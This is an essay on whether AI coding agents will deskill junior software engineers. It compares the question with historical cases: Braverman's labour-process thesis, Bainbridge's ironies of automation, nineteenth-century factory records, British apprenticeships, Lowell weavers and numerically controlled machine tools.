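# Deskilling and Junior Software Engineers: What Earlier Automated Trades Show About Learning to Code with AI

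## How a trade is learned, and what deskilling means

Deskilling is a fall in the skill that a job demands, or in the skill of the people who do it, after a machine takes over part of the work or the work is divided differently. Sociologists have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly in relation to factories and offices. The argument became more urgent in software engineering in the 2020s, once AI systems could write the kind of code beginners used to practise on. If new engineers no longer do the work that taught experienced ones, there may be too few people able to check the AI's code. Other trades have faced the same prospect, and in some the old skill turned out to be unnecessary.

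Suppose a junior engineer (someone in roughly the first three years of paid software work) asks a coding agent to change how an online shop pays refunds. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. The new code passes its tests, a colleague approves it, and it goes live. Ten days later, a few customers are refunded twice. Somebody has to work out which of a dozen connected programs caused the error, and the junior engineer who submitted the change did not write it and may never have understood it.

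In early 2026 the Financial Times obtained an internal Amazon email about a run of outages. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, a briefing linked a trend of incidents to AI-assisted changes, and junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents under discussion involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had no such approval rule. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how AI-written code affects a website's reliability. But any company that did adopt such a rule would depend on a supply of senior engineers, who first have to learn the trade.

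### Three changes under one name

People who write about deskilling often don't distinguish a change in a job from a change in a person. In *Deskilling dilemma*, a paper on medical education, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) define the word as a reduction in the skill a task requires and then, in the next sentence, as the erosion of a clinician's own reasoning.

*Job deskilling* happens when a job changes so that it demands less skill, regardless of how skilled the workers are. Around 1900 the American engineer Frederick Taylor urged factories to move planning out of the workshop and into an office. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) quotes Taylor's argument that an intelligent labourer could then do much of a machinist's work. This deskilled the job, even though the labourer who took it may well have learned new skills.

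*Skill loss* is the decline of an ability a person once had, usually from lack of practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) describes an industrial operator who used to control a process by hand but then only watched an automatic controller. When the operator takes over again, they are as clumsy as a novice.

*Skill never acquired* is an ability that a newcomer fails to develop because the tool did the work that would have taught it. Writers on medical training call this "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also describes "mis-skilling", in which someone learns an AI's error as if it were correct. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* applies the concept in its title to a trial in which mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz minutes later, compared with 67%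 for those without one.

Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for another. The quiz tested people on something none of them knew beforehand, so it cannot show that a veteran would forget what she knows. Job advertisements and census tables describe jobs, not the skills of the people who hold them. A machinist who spends the day feeding a machine he could set up himself is in a deskilled job but has not yet lost any skill. The same confusion appears in research on software. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of how junior and senior engineers see the change, cites Braverman for deskilling as the erosion of human expertise, although his book is mainly about how employers design jobs.

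### Learning by doing the simple parts

Apprenticeship is learning a trade by doing its simpler work under people who have mastered it, with or without a formal contract. Braverman started as an apprentice in a Brooklyn naval shipyard in 1937 and worked as a coppersmith. He writes that a craft apprenticeship commonly included algebra, geometry, trigonometry, the properties of materials and mechanical drawing. He thought these lessons mattered less than having to use them every day at work.

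Much of what an apprentice learns is tacit knowledge, which comes mostly from practice and can't be fully put into words. Braverman reprints an editorial from the journal of the American moulders, the foundry workers who prepare moulds for molten metal. Its writer describes the essence of a craft as "something stored up in the mind of the worker". Part of this is familiarity with tools and materials, but the writer thought the larger part was the ability to cope when materials or conditions vary. The writer also warned that employers were collecting this knowledge and handing it back as minute instructions, so he or she evidently believed that much of it could be written down. How much of a craft is tacit is an open question in every trade, and the answer determines how much a newcomer can learn from a manual or an AI's explanation.

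In an apprenticeship, the beginner does useful, low-paid work in exchange for instruction, which takes the master's time. At first the beginner is slow and spoils things, so the employer loses money. Later the work is worth more than the wage, and the employer recovers the loss if the apprentice stays. This arrangement requires a supply of tasks that are easy enough for a beginner and useful enough for an employer to want done.

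Software engineering had many such tasks. According to *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (2025), a junior engineer before AI might spend much of the time on boilerplate (the repetitive code that every program needs), fixing simple bugs and turning written specifications into code. *Coding With AI* (2025) describes the usual order as single functions and small applications first, then whole systems. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* notes that employers expected newcomers to bring basic coding skills and develop the rest on the job.

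Newcomers learned from work that the firm wanted done anyway, such as fixing small bugs. Suppose dates appear wrongly for users in one country. The repair takes one line, but finding that line takes a day, during which the newcomer reads a lot of other people's code, learns to reproduce a fault on purpose, and learns to use a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so that a person can inspect it. In code review, a more experienced colleague reads the change before it joins the shared code, asks why it handles one case and ignores another, and sends it back. On many teams, the engineer whose change breaks the service helps to repair it, sometimes at night, and afterwards explains to the others what went wrong. Nobody designed this work as a curriculum, and some of it taught very little, such as writing the tenth piece of boilerplate.

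Some of these habits are already fading among working engineers. In the survey behind *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that with AI they break problems into parts less, use the debugger less and read documentation less. The survey doesn't show what they could still do without AI, which would take an unassisted test to find out.

### Braverman's thesis and the objections to it

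Braverman's explanation of why jobs lose skill starts from the employment contract. An employer buys a worker's time, but not a fixed amount of work. Workers who understand the job better than their manager does largely decide for themselves how much they do. Taylor's "scientific management" was a remedy for this, and Braverman reduces it to three principles. First, managers study the work and collect the workers' knowledge of it. Second, they move all planning into an office. Third, they use the knowledge they have collected to prescribe each task, its method and the time allowed. Braverman calls the second principle "the separation of conception from execution", and it is the centre of his thesis.

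The separation gave the employer control and made labour cheaper. Braverman takes the second point from Charles Babbage, who observed in 1832 that an employer who divides a job into parts can buy only the skill that each part requires. A single craftsman doing the whole job would need the skill for the hardest part and would have to be paid for it. Taylor was open about wanting machines run by men "of smaller calibre and attainments".

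In Braverman's account, deskilling comes less from machinery than from how employers organise work. He points out that modern technology often recombines divided work. In his example, one machine now performs all the steps of pin-making that Adam Smith saw divided among many workers, and a group of workers could in principle design, run and repair it together. In his view, employers keep the work divided to keep wages low and workers obedient.

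Braverman himself called it too simple to say that capitalism forces workers into steadily simpler labour, though he is often criticised for holding that view. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) complains that many readers reduce his book to that claim.

The objection from aggregate figures is harder to answer. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, reports that between 1900 and 2000 machine operatives and non-farm labourers fell from 26% of the American workforce to 12%, while professional and technical workers rose from 4% to 16%. The share of 17-year-olds who had finished high school rose from 6% to over 80%. Braverman had anticipated such data and distrusted them. He argued that the census ignores the many skills of farm workers, counts factory hands as semi-skilled merely because they work at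 a machine, groups the middle class with the working class, and misses the loss of skill within the crafts. He also thought that schooling had outrun what jobs require. Adler grants some truth to all of this but still finds that it would take a huge effort of imagination to reconcile the figures with general deskilling. Almost all studies with independent measures of skill report a modest rise. For the economy as a whole, Adler's case is stronger than Braverman's.

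A rising national average does little for workers in a trade that is losing its skills, though. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, described deskilling as local and short-term, within a long-term rise in skill. Moulders, for example, can lose their craft in the same decade in which the country trains more engineers.

Other critics doubt that managers pursue deskilling so single-mindedly. Chris Smith, in *Rediscovery of the Labour Process*, surveys forty years of this debate and concludes that the degradation of work is one tendency among several. Michael Burawoy, who studied a Chicago machine shop from the inside, found that managers won workers' consent where Braverman would have expected coercion. Feminist historians showed that "skilled" was partly a label that male craftsmen defended against women. Because national training systems differ, the thesis fits Britain and the United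 States better than the German-speaking countries, where craft apprenticeships are strong, although researchers found managers there too who were bent on replacing skill. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, added criticisms of method, drawn largely from the computerisation of clerical work.

The deskilling thesis does not fit coding agents well. Taylor took planning away from the people who did the work, whereas a coding agent first takes over the execution and leaves a person to say what the program should do. But junior engineers' work was mostly execution, and they learned to plan by doing it.

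### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge wrote about the control rooms of process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and her worry was nearly the opposite of Braverman's. She worried that operators would end up with jobs that were too hard, rather than too easy.

She begins with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to replace the operator with automation. The designer can automate only the tasks he understands well enough to specify. The operator keeps the rest, an arbitrary collection that includes the abnormal cases. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

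Taking over a process from automatic control requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make it swing back and forth around the target. Without practice, experienced operators gradually perform more like beginners. Worse, they can no longer tell whether an odd reading means a fault in the plant or their own misjudgement. They also take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, even though lack of practice has weakened theirs.

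Diagnosis poses a similar problem. People retrieve knowledge easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that working knowledge of a process develops only through using it and seeing the results. People don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those on manual control used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who steps in during an emergency has no time to do this.

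Watching is no easier. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happened. An operator who has to write down the readings can copy the numbers without noticing what they are. The company installed the computer because it decides faster and on more factors than a person can, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

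Bainbridge reported "some concern" that the automated plants of 1983, which former manual operators monitored, were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. She gives the concern one sentence and offers no data for it. If it is right, a newly automated plant will look safe for as long as the former manual operators stay, and a good record in those years is weak evidence of how the plant will perform after they leave. Skill that was never acquired also needs a different remedy from skill that has been lost. For veterans, Bainbridge suggests a period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Newcomers must build the skill from nothing, and a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommends teaching them general strategies for unfamiliar trouble. On her account, the most successful systems may need the most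 spending on training, because operators rarely have to intervene in them. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed cases from three fields and found that the ironies remained, although the technology had become faster and more reliable.

Software failures can be easier to handle than failures in a chemical plant, because an engineer can often restore yesterday's version of a program and then look for the fault without hurry. This resembles what Bainbridge treats as the easy case, a process that operators can shut down simply and cheaply, but someone still has to find the fault. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents have shifted the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells AI-powered tools for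 tracing the causes of failures and so has a commercial interest in the result, but it is also what Bainbridge's argument would lead us to expect.

### How the supply of skilled people can fail

A trade can run short of skilled people because the tasks beginners learn on disappear. *Coding With AI* predicts this for software. As AI takes over function-level work, engineers would lose their usual starting point and have to reach system-level work without it. A firm can then have plenty of willing juniors but no suitable work for them. It would need to invent exercises, as airlines do with simulators, and pay for hours that produce nothing it can sell.

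Juniors can also *do the tasks without learning*. The junior still gets the ticket for the wrongly displayed date, but hands it to an agent and closes it in ten minutes. One junior engineer in *From Junior to Senior* (2026) said that with an agent the job might go faster this time, but perhaps not the next. The tickets close and the code works, so nothing looks different from the outside, and the junior may not notice either. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites research suggesting that people who rely on AI can be unaware that their skills are decaying. But this failure depends heavily on how people use the tool. Another junior in *From Junior to Senior* had replaced video crash courses with small worked examples from an AI, and seniors in the same study thought that juniors could learn new technology faster this way.

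Another possibility is that *beginners are not hired* at all. If an agent does the simple work for less than a junior's wage, the employer gets little in return for teaching a junior, and the apprenticeship bargain breaks down. The juniors who are hired may learn very well, but the trade still shrinks because fewer beginners enter it.

Juniors' hiring and their learning are separate problems, and neither hiring figures nor experiments on learning can measure both. A subsidy for junior posts would help with hiring, but it would not help a junior learn if an AI agent closes all of their tickets. The two problems can also occur together. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* uses the term "skill pipeline problem" for the case in which firms hire fewer juniors and those juniors learn less. It stresses that the effects are delayed, because a junior who learned badly in 2025 would not be expected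 to do senior work before 2030 to 2035. Having enough senior engineers in 2026 therefore does not show that the problem has been avoided.

The loss of a skill matters only as far as the trade still needs it, and two papers disagree about how much software engineers still need to understand code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that juniors cannot learn by writing specifications for an AI instead of code, because writing a precise specification requires a deep understanding of code and of how systems behave. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* interprets its survey as a sign that even reading code is becoming less relevant, while engineers get better at designing systems and directing agents. If the work is moving that way, some of what today's juniors fail to learn is no greater a loss than missing more practice at boilerplate.

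## Artisans and factory machines in the nineteenth century

In the nineteenth century, factories took over the making of shoes, cloth and hundreds of other goods from artisans who worked largely by hand. Historians have long held that less skilled machine operatives replaced these artisans. They could rarely test this because they had no record of who did the same piece of work before and after the change. A survey by the American government provides such a record.

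### Matching hand work with factory work

In 1894 Congress ordered the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to compare the productive power of hand and machine labour. Wright's agents chose narrowly defined products, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade calf lace shoes, and went first to a modern factory. They listed every operation in order, with the worker's job title and the time taken, using the firm's books and its foremen's knowledge. Then they looked for someone who still made the same article in the old way. For about a quarter of the products they found a rural workshop that could supply the information. For the rest they had to track down employers or workmen who had once made the article by hand, and one account went back to 1813. Wright's staff then matched the operations, pairing the cutting of sock linings in the shoemaker's shop, for example, with the same task in the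 factory. The results appeared in 1899 as the Hand and Machine Labor study.

In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode digitised these tables and analysed 4,398 matches between hand and factory operations, covering 550 products. About 77% pair one hand operation with one factory operation. Most of the others pair one hand operation with the several operations the factory split it into. The economists left out operations that existed only in the workshop or only in the factory, because these had no counterpart.

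The survey recorded job titles but not skill, so two members of the team independently assigned each of 1,703 titles to an occupation in the 1950 census, agreeing on about 94%. They then sorted the occupations into white-collar workers, skilled manual workers, semi-skilled operatives and common labourers. This grading goes back to Alba Edwards, a census official who in 1917 reserved "skilled" for manual occupations that required judgement, dexterity, and either long training or an apprenticeship. Semi-skilled occupations needed little or no training beforehand. Atack and colleagues counted an operation as deskilled if operatives and labourers accounted for a larger share of the time spent on it in the factory than in the workshop.

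By this measure, less skilled workers took over in about 36% of operations. The average share of time worked by skilled manual workers fell from 43% to 12%. Operatives usually took over either all of a craftsman's work or none of it.

### How much the machines explain

Owners installed steam power where they expected it to pay, and those operations may have differed from others in ways that also affected who did them. Simply comparing operations that used steam power with those that didn't therefore couldn't isolate the effect of steam. To do that, Atack and colleagues needed an *instrumental variable*, something that made steam power more likely but could affect the workers' skill only through steam power.

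The team used verbs to predict which operations would use power in the factory. The description of each hand operation usually began with a word such as "cutting" or "finishing". A team member who knew the history of technology sorted these words, without looking at the survey, by whether the activity could have been mechanised by the end of the century. Cutting, sewing and stitching went into one group, and making, overseeing and marking into the other. Operations with a mechanisable verb were about 31 percentage points more likely to use power in the factory. The team then estimated how far deskilling followed the differences in power use that the verbs predicted, leaving out all other differences.

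On this estimate, power made an operation about 10 percentage points more likely to be deskilled. Since 55% of the factory operations used power, power accounts for 0.101 × 0.553 ≈ 0.056 of the average deskilling rate of 0.357, or about 16%. A regression without the instrument gives 7%.

The weak point is the assumption that the verb has no direct connection with skill. "Overseeing" is among the most common verbs in the unmechanisable group, and the coding treats a foreman as skilled in both workshop and factory. Skilled workers would have kept doing such operations whatever engines could do, so the 16% figure overstates how much of the deskilling was due to power. Correcting for this would strengthen the finding that power explains only a small part.

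Division of labour explains much more. The average worker in a hand workshop performed 49% of the operations needed to make a product, against 9% in a factory. In a second regression that also controls for the scale of production, this difference accounts for about 45% of the deskilling. Power accounts for only 8%, and its effect is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Atack and colleagues have no instrument for division of labour and don't claim to have shown that it caused the deskilling, but simpler figures also support this explanation. Even in factory operations that used no power, where steam cannot have displaced skilled workers, their share of the time fell from 42% to 18%. Babbage's point that dividing labour makes it cheaper would explain this fall.

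These figures probably exaggerate the changes in American manufacturing generally, because Wright's agents looked for the most advanced factories and the most old-fashioned workshops. *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, by Katz and Margo, uses broader census data and describes manufacturing as "hollowed out", because the share of artisans fell while the shares of office workers and of operatives and labourers both rose. Katz and Margo find no deskilling in the economy as a whole, which agrees with Adler's figures for the following century.

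### What job titles leave out

Job titles describe the job rather than the person doing it. Edwards's definition of skill includes long training, so someone who mastered a difficult job without it counts as semi-skilled. Atack and colleagues also put craftsmen's helpers and apprentices in the semi-skilled group, so their figures can't distinguish a boy learning a whole craft from an operative who will do one task for years.

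Job titles also do not show whether workers lost a skill or never acquired it, a difference Atack and colleagues point out. They had to leave out operations found only in factories, so they could not count any new skilled work in those operations.

For many ordinary goods, it seems a factory could do without anyone who knew how to make the whole product. The same operation took on average 17% as long in the factory as by hand, and Wright's staff judged the handmade version better for only a small fraction of products. They had tried to choose products for which the factory version was at least as good, though, so their judgments don't prove that factories generally matched the artisans' quality.

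### British apprentices on one machine

British records contain more detail about how beginners learned. A 1563 statute required apprentices to serve for at least seven years. They lived in the master's house under an indenture, a contract that set out what each side owed the other. Cowman (2014) explains in *Apprenticeships in Britain c. 1890* that apprenticeship continued after the statute was repealed in 1814, but as a freely agreed contract with no standard length. By 1900 most apprentices lived at home and earned a small wage, and many had no indenture.

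Knox's *Apprenticeship and De-skilling in Britain, 1850-1914* follows the change through engineering, shipbuilding, building and printing. Engineering firms divided their works into departments and separated the turner, who shaped metal on a lathe, from the fitter, who made the parts fit together. A boy could become productive in one department fairly quickly, but if he moved to the next he would be a beginner again, and the employer would lose money on him again. One Glasgow employer said it was a waste of money to put an apprentice on a valuable machine "unless he is specialised to it".

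Semi-automatic machines made this more profitable after 1890. In 1904 the shipbuilding employers estimated that an apprentice with a new machine could cut the labour cost of caulking (sealing the seams between a ship's plates) by 50 to 60%. A boilermakers' delegate from Middlesbrough complained that boys were doing men's work for about a quarter of the pay. Employers were gaining much more from apprenticeships while providing less instruction.

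Apprentices increasingly behaved like other employees. They changed firms for better pay, and a regional association of Scottish engineering employers recorded 23 disputes involving them between 1893 and 1914. A Glasgow surgeon who certified young workers estimated that only 50 to 55% of apprentices in engineering and shipbuilding completed their apprenticeships.

Some trades kept more of the old system. Printing still had regular seven-year terms in the 1880s, and plumbers still used indentures widely. Cowman notes that hairdressers' employers forbade their members to teach anyone who was not indentured for at least four years. But a long term did not guarantee thorough teaching. Printers' union branches in Edinburgh and Dundee reported that employers had no system of training. Varied work seems to have protected all-round skill better. Ships and railway engines were often built to one customer's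 order, which limited mass production, and Knox finds that rural workshops demanded a wider range of skills than urban ones.

Unions tried to limit the number of apprentices for each journeyman, or qualified craftsman. According to the Middlesbrough delegate, the boilermakers had a limit of one apprentice to five journeymen until employers forced them to drop it in 1899. The engineers' union had no enforceable limit in most districts. Unions also supported better training, partly for the journeymen's sake. The London printing unions expected that a boy who spent more time learning would produce less and so be less of a threat to the journeymen.

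Large printing firms had their own reason to agree, because small competitors were undercutting them with cheap apprentices. Employers and unions in Edinburgh set up a joint training scheme in 1912. A national scheme for the building trade followed in 1916. It included at least eight hours a week of technical training during working hours, but it came in the middle of the war and attracted little support.

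### Was the training still real?

In *Skill and the English Working Class, 1870–1914*, Charles More (1980) argues that the general level of skill stayed high because technical knowledge became more important as manual dexterity became less so. He studies apprenticeship alongside industries such as steelmaking, which needed skilled workers but took no apprentices. Knox reports him as arguing that the apprenticeship bargain still held, because the employer wanted skilled work at a low wage and the apprentice wanted a trade with secure earnings.

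Knox replies that custom, not the difficulty of the work, set the length of an apprenticeship. More himself accepts this for the usual five-year term. During the First World War, the Ministry of Munitions found that unskilled men could learn to set up and maintain straightforward machine tools in four to six weeks. This is good evidence that simple machine work didn't need five years of training, but it shows little about how long the harder jobs in an engineering works took to learn.

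The disagreement is largely about when an employer began to profit from an apprentice. In More's account the profit comes late, so the employer needs the apprentice to stay, and if the Glasgow surgeon was right, nearly half did not. The argument is also much weaker if a boy working one machine earns his employer a profit almost from the start. Knox is more convincing on engineering and shipbuilding after 1890, where he can show what employers saved. Elsewhere he relies heavily on complaints from union officials, who had an interest in restricting apprentice labour. He warns that practice varied too much between trades and towns to say confidently how skilled people were.

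Some workers kept learning after a narrow apprenticeship. *Skill and the Struggle for Power at the Workplace* (1981), a review article on More's book and a rival account by Richard Price, describes people who learned by moving between machines or shops. Others learned semi-skilled work by "following up", which meant doing a full-time job while learning from the man above them, as in cotton spinning and on the railways. The apprentices who changed firms for higher wages may have learned skills that no single employer would have taught them.

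### Learning to tend looms at Lowell

Factory machines also required skills that no artisan had needed. The economist James Bessen studied a weaving room with 144 power looms in Lowell, Massachusetts, using payroll records from 1833 to 1855. A power loom raised the threads and threw the shuttle by itself. The weaver replaced empty bobbins, mended broken threads and watched for faults before they spoiled the cloth. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, estimates that a new weaver might keep a loom running only 20% of the time, because she was slow, caused faults and noticed others too late. New weavers improved quickly at first and then more gradually, over six months or longer.

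In 1842 the Lowell mills gave each weaver three looms instead of two. Most of the weavers were already quite experienced, but they couldn't keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15%. The looms returned to their old speed after roughly a year and a half. In Bessen's view, the weavers were learning to anticipate stoppages and to coordinate their work across three machines.

Some historians have called this exploitation and suggested that the weavers simply worked harder. Bessen accepts that they may have, but he doesn't think effort explains when output rose. The mills paid by the piece and didn't cut the rate until August 1842, so the incentive to work hard was greatest in June and July. Output per weaver showed no clear rise until early 1844.

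Between 1835 and 1855, weavers' output per hour grew by 2.9% a year, although the mill kept the same looms and altered them only slightly. Bessen attributes at most 0.3 percentage points of this growth to inventions and most of the rest to learning. He estimates learning by subtracting other causes, so his figure may include some extra effort. Individual beginners took months to improve, which is more direct evidence that the job was hard to learn.

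Bessen estimates that the mill lost 2,783 yards of cloth in training a weaver on two looms and 10,502 yards on three. In his model, the most profitable number of looms per weaver rises with *wT/p*, where *w* is the wage, *T* is how long the weaver stays and *p* is the value of weaving a yard of cloth. A low *p* makes the lost cloth less costly, and a long *T* gives the mill more time to recover the loss. By 1842 cloth had become cheaper relative to wages and weavers were staying longer, so adding a third loom was worth the cloth lost in training.

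Before 1842, the weavers in the Lowell mills were mostly literate farm girls who worked there temporarily, according to Bessen's *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (2003). Afterwards the mills hired more local residents, including Irish immigrants and people who could not read. Literate workers learned faster, but local workers stayed longer, and the mills invested more in training a less educated workforce.

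Bessen (2011), in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, concludes that machines removed some of the weaver's tasks and the skills they required, but made skill more valuable in the tasks that remained. Six months or a year at the looms was still much shorter than a seven-year apprenticeship. The weavers didn't learn to work a handloom, a skill the mill didn't need.

Edwards would probably have classed the Lowell weaver as semi-skilled, because she needed no training before she started, whereas the Glasgow engineering apprentice was officially learning a skilled trade. Yet the mill gave up thousands of yards of cloth while the weaver learned, and the Glasgow employer saw no profit in teaching the apprentice a second machine. The skill a job requires is therefore a poor guide to how much a beginner will be taught. The amount of teaching depended at least as much on what the employer lost while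 the beginner was slow, and on whether the beginner would stay long enough to make up the loss.

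## How numerical control divided the machinist's work

A nineteenth-century turner might know how to use only one lathe, but he usually guided its tool himself. In the 1950s American engineers began to guide tools with coded instructions instead, which they called numerical control (NC). From the mid-1970s a small computer at the machine ran the instructions, and the method became known as computer numerical control (CNC). Braverman's book gave prominence to NC as a way to separate planning from execution. But employers could also leave the planning to machinists, and researchers spent much of the 1980s investigating which employers did so.

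### One part, from drawing to metal

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool and makes round parts. A milling machine spins the cutter instead and moves the metal past it to make flat faces, slots and recesses. Suppose a customer orders 200 steel plates, each with twelve holes and a shallow rectangular recess, and allows an error of a few hundredths of a millimetre.

A machinist at a manual milling machine starts from the drawing, which gives the finished shape but not the method. He decides which face to cut first, since he will measure everything else from it, and how to clamp the plate without bending it. He picks the tools and works out how fast to spin them. For a drill *d* millimetres across and a cutting speed of *v* metres a minute, the spindle should make *n* = 1000*v*/(π*d*) turns a minute. A 10 mm drill cutting steel at 30 metres a minute should turn about 955 times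 a minute. This speed is only a starting point, and he adjusts it if the cutter chatters or the chips change colour. He moves the table with handwheels, stops a little short of the final size, measures, and takes one last thin cut.

With NC, most of these decisions come before machining starts. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, studied NC workshops in the early 1980s. OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* (1984) describes the usual arrangement, in which a "part programmer" writes the instructions away from the machine.

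For the plate, the programmer might take one corner as zero and list the position of each hole as two coordinates, with the tool, speed and depth for each. For the recess, the programmed path has to run 5 mm inside the wall, because a cutter 10 mm across removes metal for 5 mm on every side of its centre. On early machines, a punched tape carried the finished list. The controller reads one line at a time and turns it into signals for the motors. If the screw that drives the table advances it 5 mm per turn, a move of 40 mm takes eight turns. In a *closed-loop* machine, a sensor measures the position of the table or tool, and the controller corrects any difference from the programmed position. A cheaper *open-loop* machine has no such sensor, so its controller cannot correct the position if the motor fails to move as instructed.

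Someone still has to clamp the plate in the exact position the program was written for, load the right tools, run the first plate cautiously and measure it. If the cutter has worn from 10 mm to 9.96 mm, it leaves 0.02 mm too much metal on each wall of the recess, and someone must notice this and enter a correction. Planning a job and preparing the machine, tools and workpiece for it is called *setup*. After setup, someone has to load each of the remaining 199 plates, watch the machine and unload the plate. An employer can give the programming to one person, the setup to another and the running to a third, whereas on the manual machine a single machinist normally did all of it.

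### Record-playback and the reasons NC won

In the late 1940s, engineers at General Electric and elsewhere built machines on another principle, record-playback. A machinist made the first piece by hand while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape. When the tape was played back, motors repeated those movements to make the next piece. If the machinist had slowed down in a corner because the cutter began to chatter, the machine slowed down there too, although nobody had written a rule about corners. The recording thus captured part of his tacit knowledge, and the workshop needed a skilled machinist to make every new tape.

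The historian David Noble argues in *Forces of Production* (1984) that NC prevailed over record-playback only partly on technical merit. The US Air Force paid for NC's development, the engineers preferred a method that specified everything mathematically, and managers liked a machine whose instructions came from an office rather than the shop floor.

The economic history supports the point about the Air Force. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) traces the first NC machine to a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed it in the early 1950s under an Air Force contract. The machine was extremely precise but too expensive to sell commercially. When firms began buying NC machines in the late 1950s, most of the buyers were in the aircraft industry. Many contracts there were "cost-plus",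 which meant the government covered the manufacturer's costs and added a profit, so manufacturers with these contracts had little reason to mind the price.

But the Air Force also had a technical reason to want NC. The early machines made helicopter rotor parts that required more precision than even skilled machinists could easily achieve by hand. Record-playback could not have solved that problem, because a machinist cannot record a cut he cannot make. A recording also keeps the machinist's small errors, and if the customer changes one dimension, the machinist may have to cut and record the piece again.

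Adler accepts that Noble documents managers' intention to deskill, but objects that Noble doesn't show it counted for more than the machines' performance. It is easy to show that managers had some influence on a machine's design, but very hard to prove that their wish for control was the main influence. Adler also doubts the common idea that machines embody workers' skills. He argues that engineers increasingly start from what science and technology allow rather than from how a worker does the job. Record-playback did start from how the worker did the job, so on this view its disappearance can be explained without a conspiracy.

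The journalist James Fallows, who reviewed Noble's book for The New York Review of Books in 1984, admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills. One reader, B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, went further in a letter that December. Kuttner pointed out that more than half of tool-and-die firms had fewer than ten employees, which makes them unlikely agents of "capitalism in the large". These firms bought NC because it suited batches of roughly 50 to 2,000 pieces. Special-purpose machines were more economical for larger batches, and hand work was more economical for smaller ones. Kuttner had never seen the change to NC succeed without an experienced machinist in control of it, and thought that this machinist now controlled the planning too.

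Kuttner estimated that small workshops of this kind had about 90% of all NC machines. Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines, so Kuttner was probably describing a minority of them, although the smallest plants were increasing their share as prices fell. Small firms also shared some of the motives that Noble describes. Owners and managers of the seven small workshops that OTA visited valued NC for complex parts and repeatable results, but also because it reduced their dependence on scarce machinists and gave them more control over production. One owner recalled spending "half my life on my hands and knees begging somebody to stay".

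Noble's account is weakest on how NC spread beyond the aircraft industry. In the late 1960s Japanese manufacturers, with government support, developed cheaper and less precise open-loop machines for small and medium-sized firms, and according to Boustan and colleagues they dominated production by the early 1970s. US Air Force funding doesn't explain why small Japanese firms bought NC lathes. But the Japanese designers could build on two decades of work on NC, so their success doesn't show that record-playback would have lost to NC with equal funding.

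In 1983 researchers in Manchester proposed reviving something close to record-playback, with software that would let an operator program a group of linked NC machines by making the first batch of parts. Some experts told OTA that this was cosmetic unless the parts changed often, because after the first batch the operator would be no better off than any other. The same objection applies to record-playback, which would have required a machinist's skill for the first of the 200 plates but only someone to feed the machine for the other 199.

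### What CNC did to production jobs

Firms that buy CNC machines differ from firms that don't. They may be growing faster, for instance, or have more trouble finding machinists, so comparing the two kinds of firm would confuse the effect of the machine with the reason for buying it. Boustan and colleagues instead calculated how exposed each of seven American metalworking industries was to CNC, using information that did not depend on what American firms chose to buy. For industry *j* in year *t*,

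exposure(*j*, *t*) = Σₖ *s*(*j*, *k*) × *C*(*k*, *t*)

where *s*(*j*, *k*) is the share of tool type *k*, such as lathes, in the value of the industry's machine tools in 1958, before CNC existed. *C*(*k*, *t*) is the CNC share of all the tools of that type that Japan, Germany and Italy had exported since 1971. Suppose that an industry's tools in 1958 were 60% lathes and 40% grinding machines, and that by some later year 70% of exported lathes and 20% of exported grinding machines had been CNC. Its exposure would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

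The measure works because different types of machine tool moved to CNC at very different speeds. CNC models made up 25% of Japan's lathe exports in 1975 and 95% in 1985, whereas grinding was harder to automate and changed later. Aircraft makers relied on boring and milling machines, which changed early, and reached an exposure of 38% by 1990. Car makers were still slightly below that level in 2000. In the few years when surveys counted the CNC machines in American plants, the measure follows the count fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.74.

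An industry with 10 percentage points more exposure, about the gap between aircraft and cars in 1990, had roughly 9% higher output per worker and 11% fewer production workers. Total employment fell by about 6%, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Employment of people with no more than a high-school education fell by 14% to 21%, and employment of college graduates rose by about 19%. Some results are fragile because the analysis covers only seven industries, and the rise in graduates disappears without the makers of precision mechanisms. Higher output per worker and fewer production workers appear in every version of the analysis.

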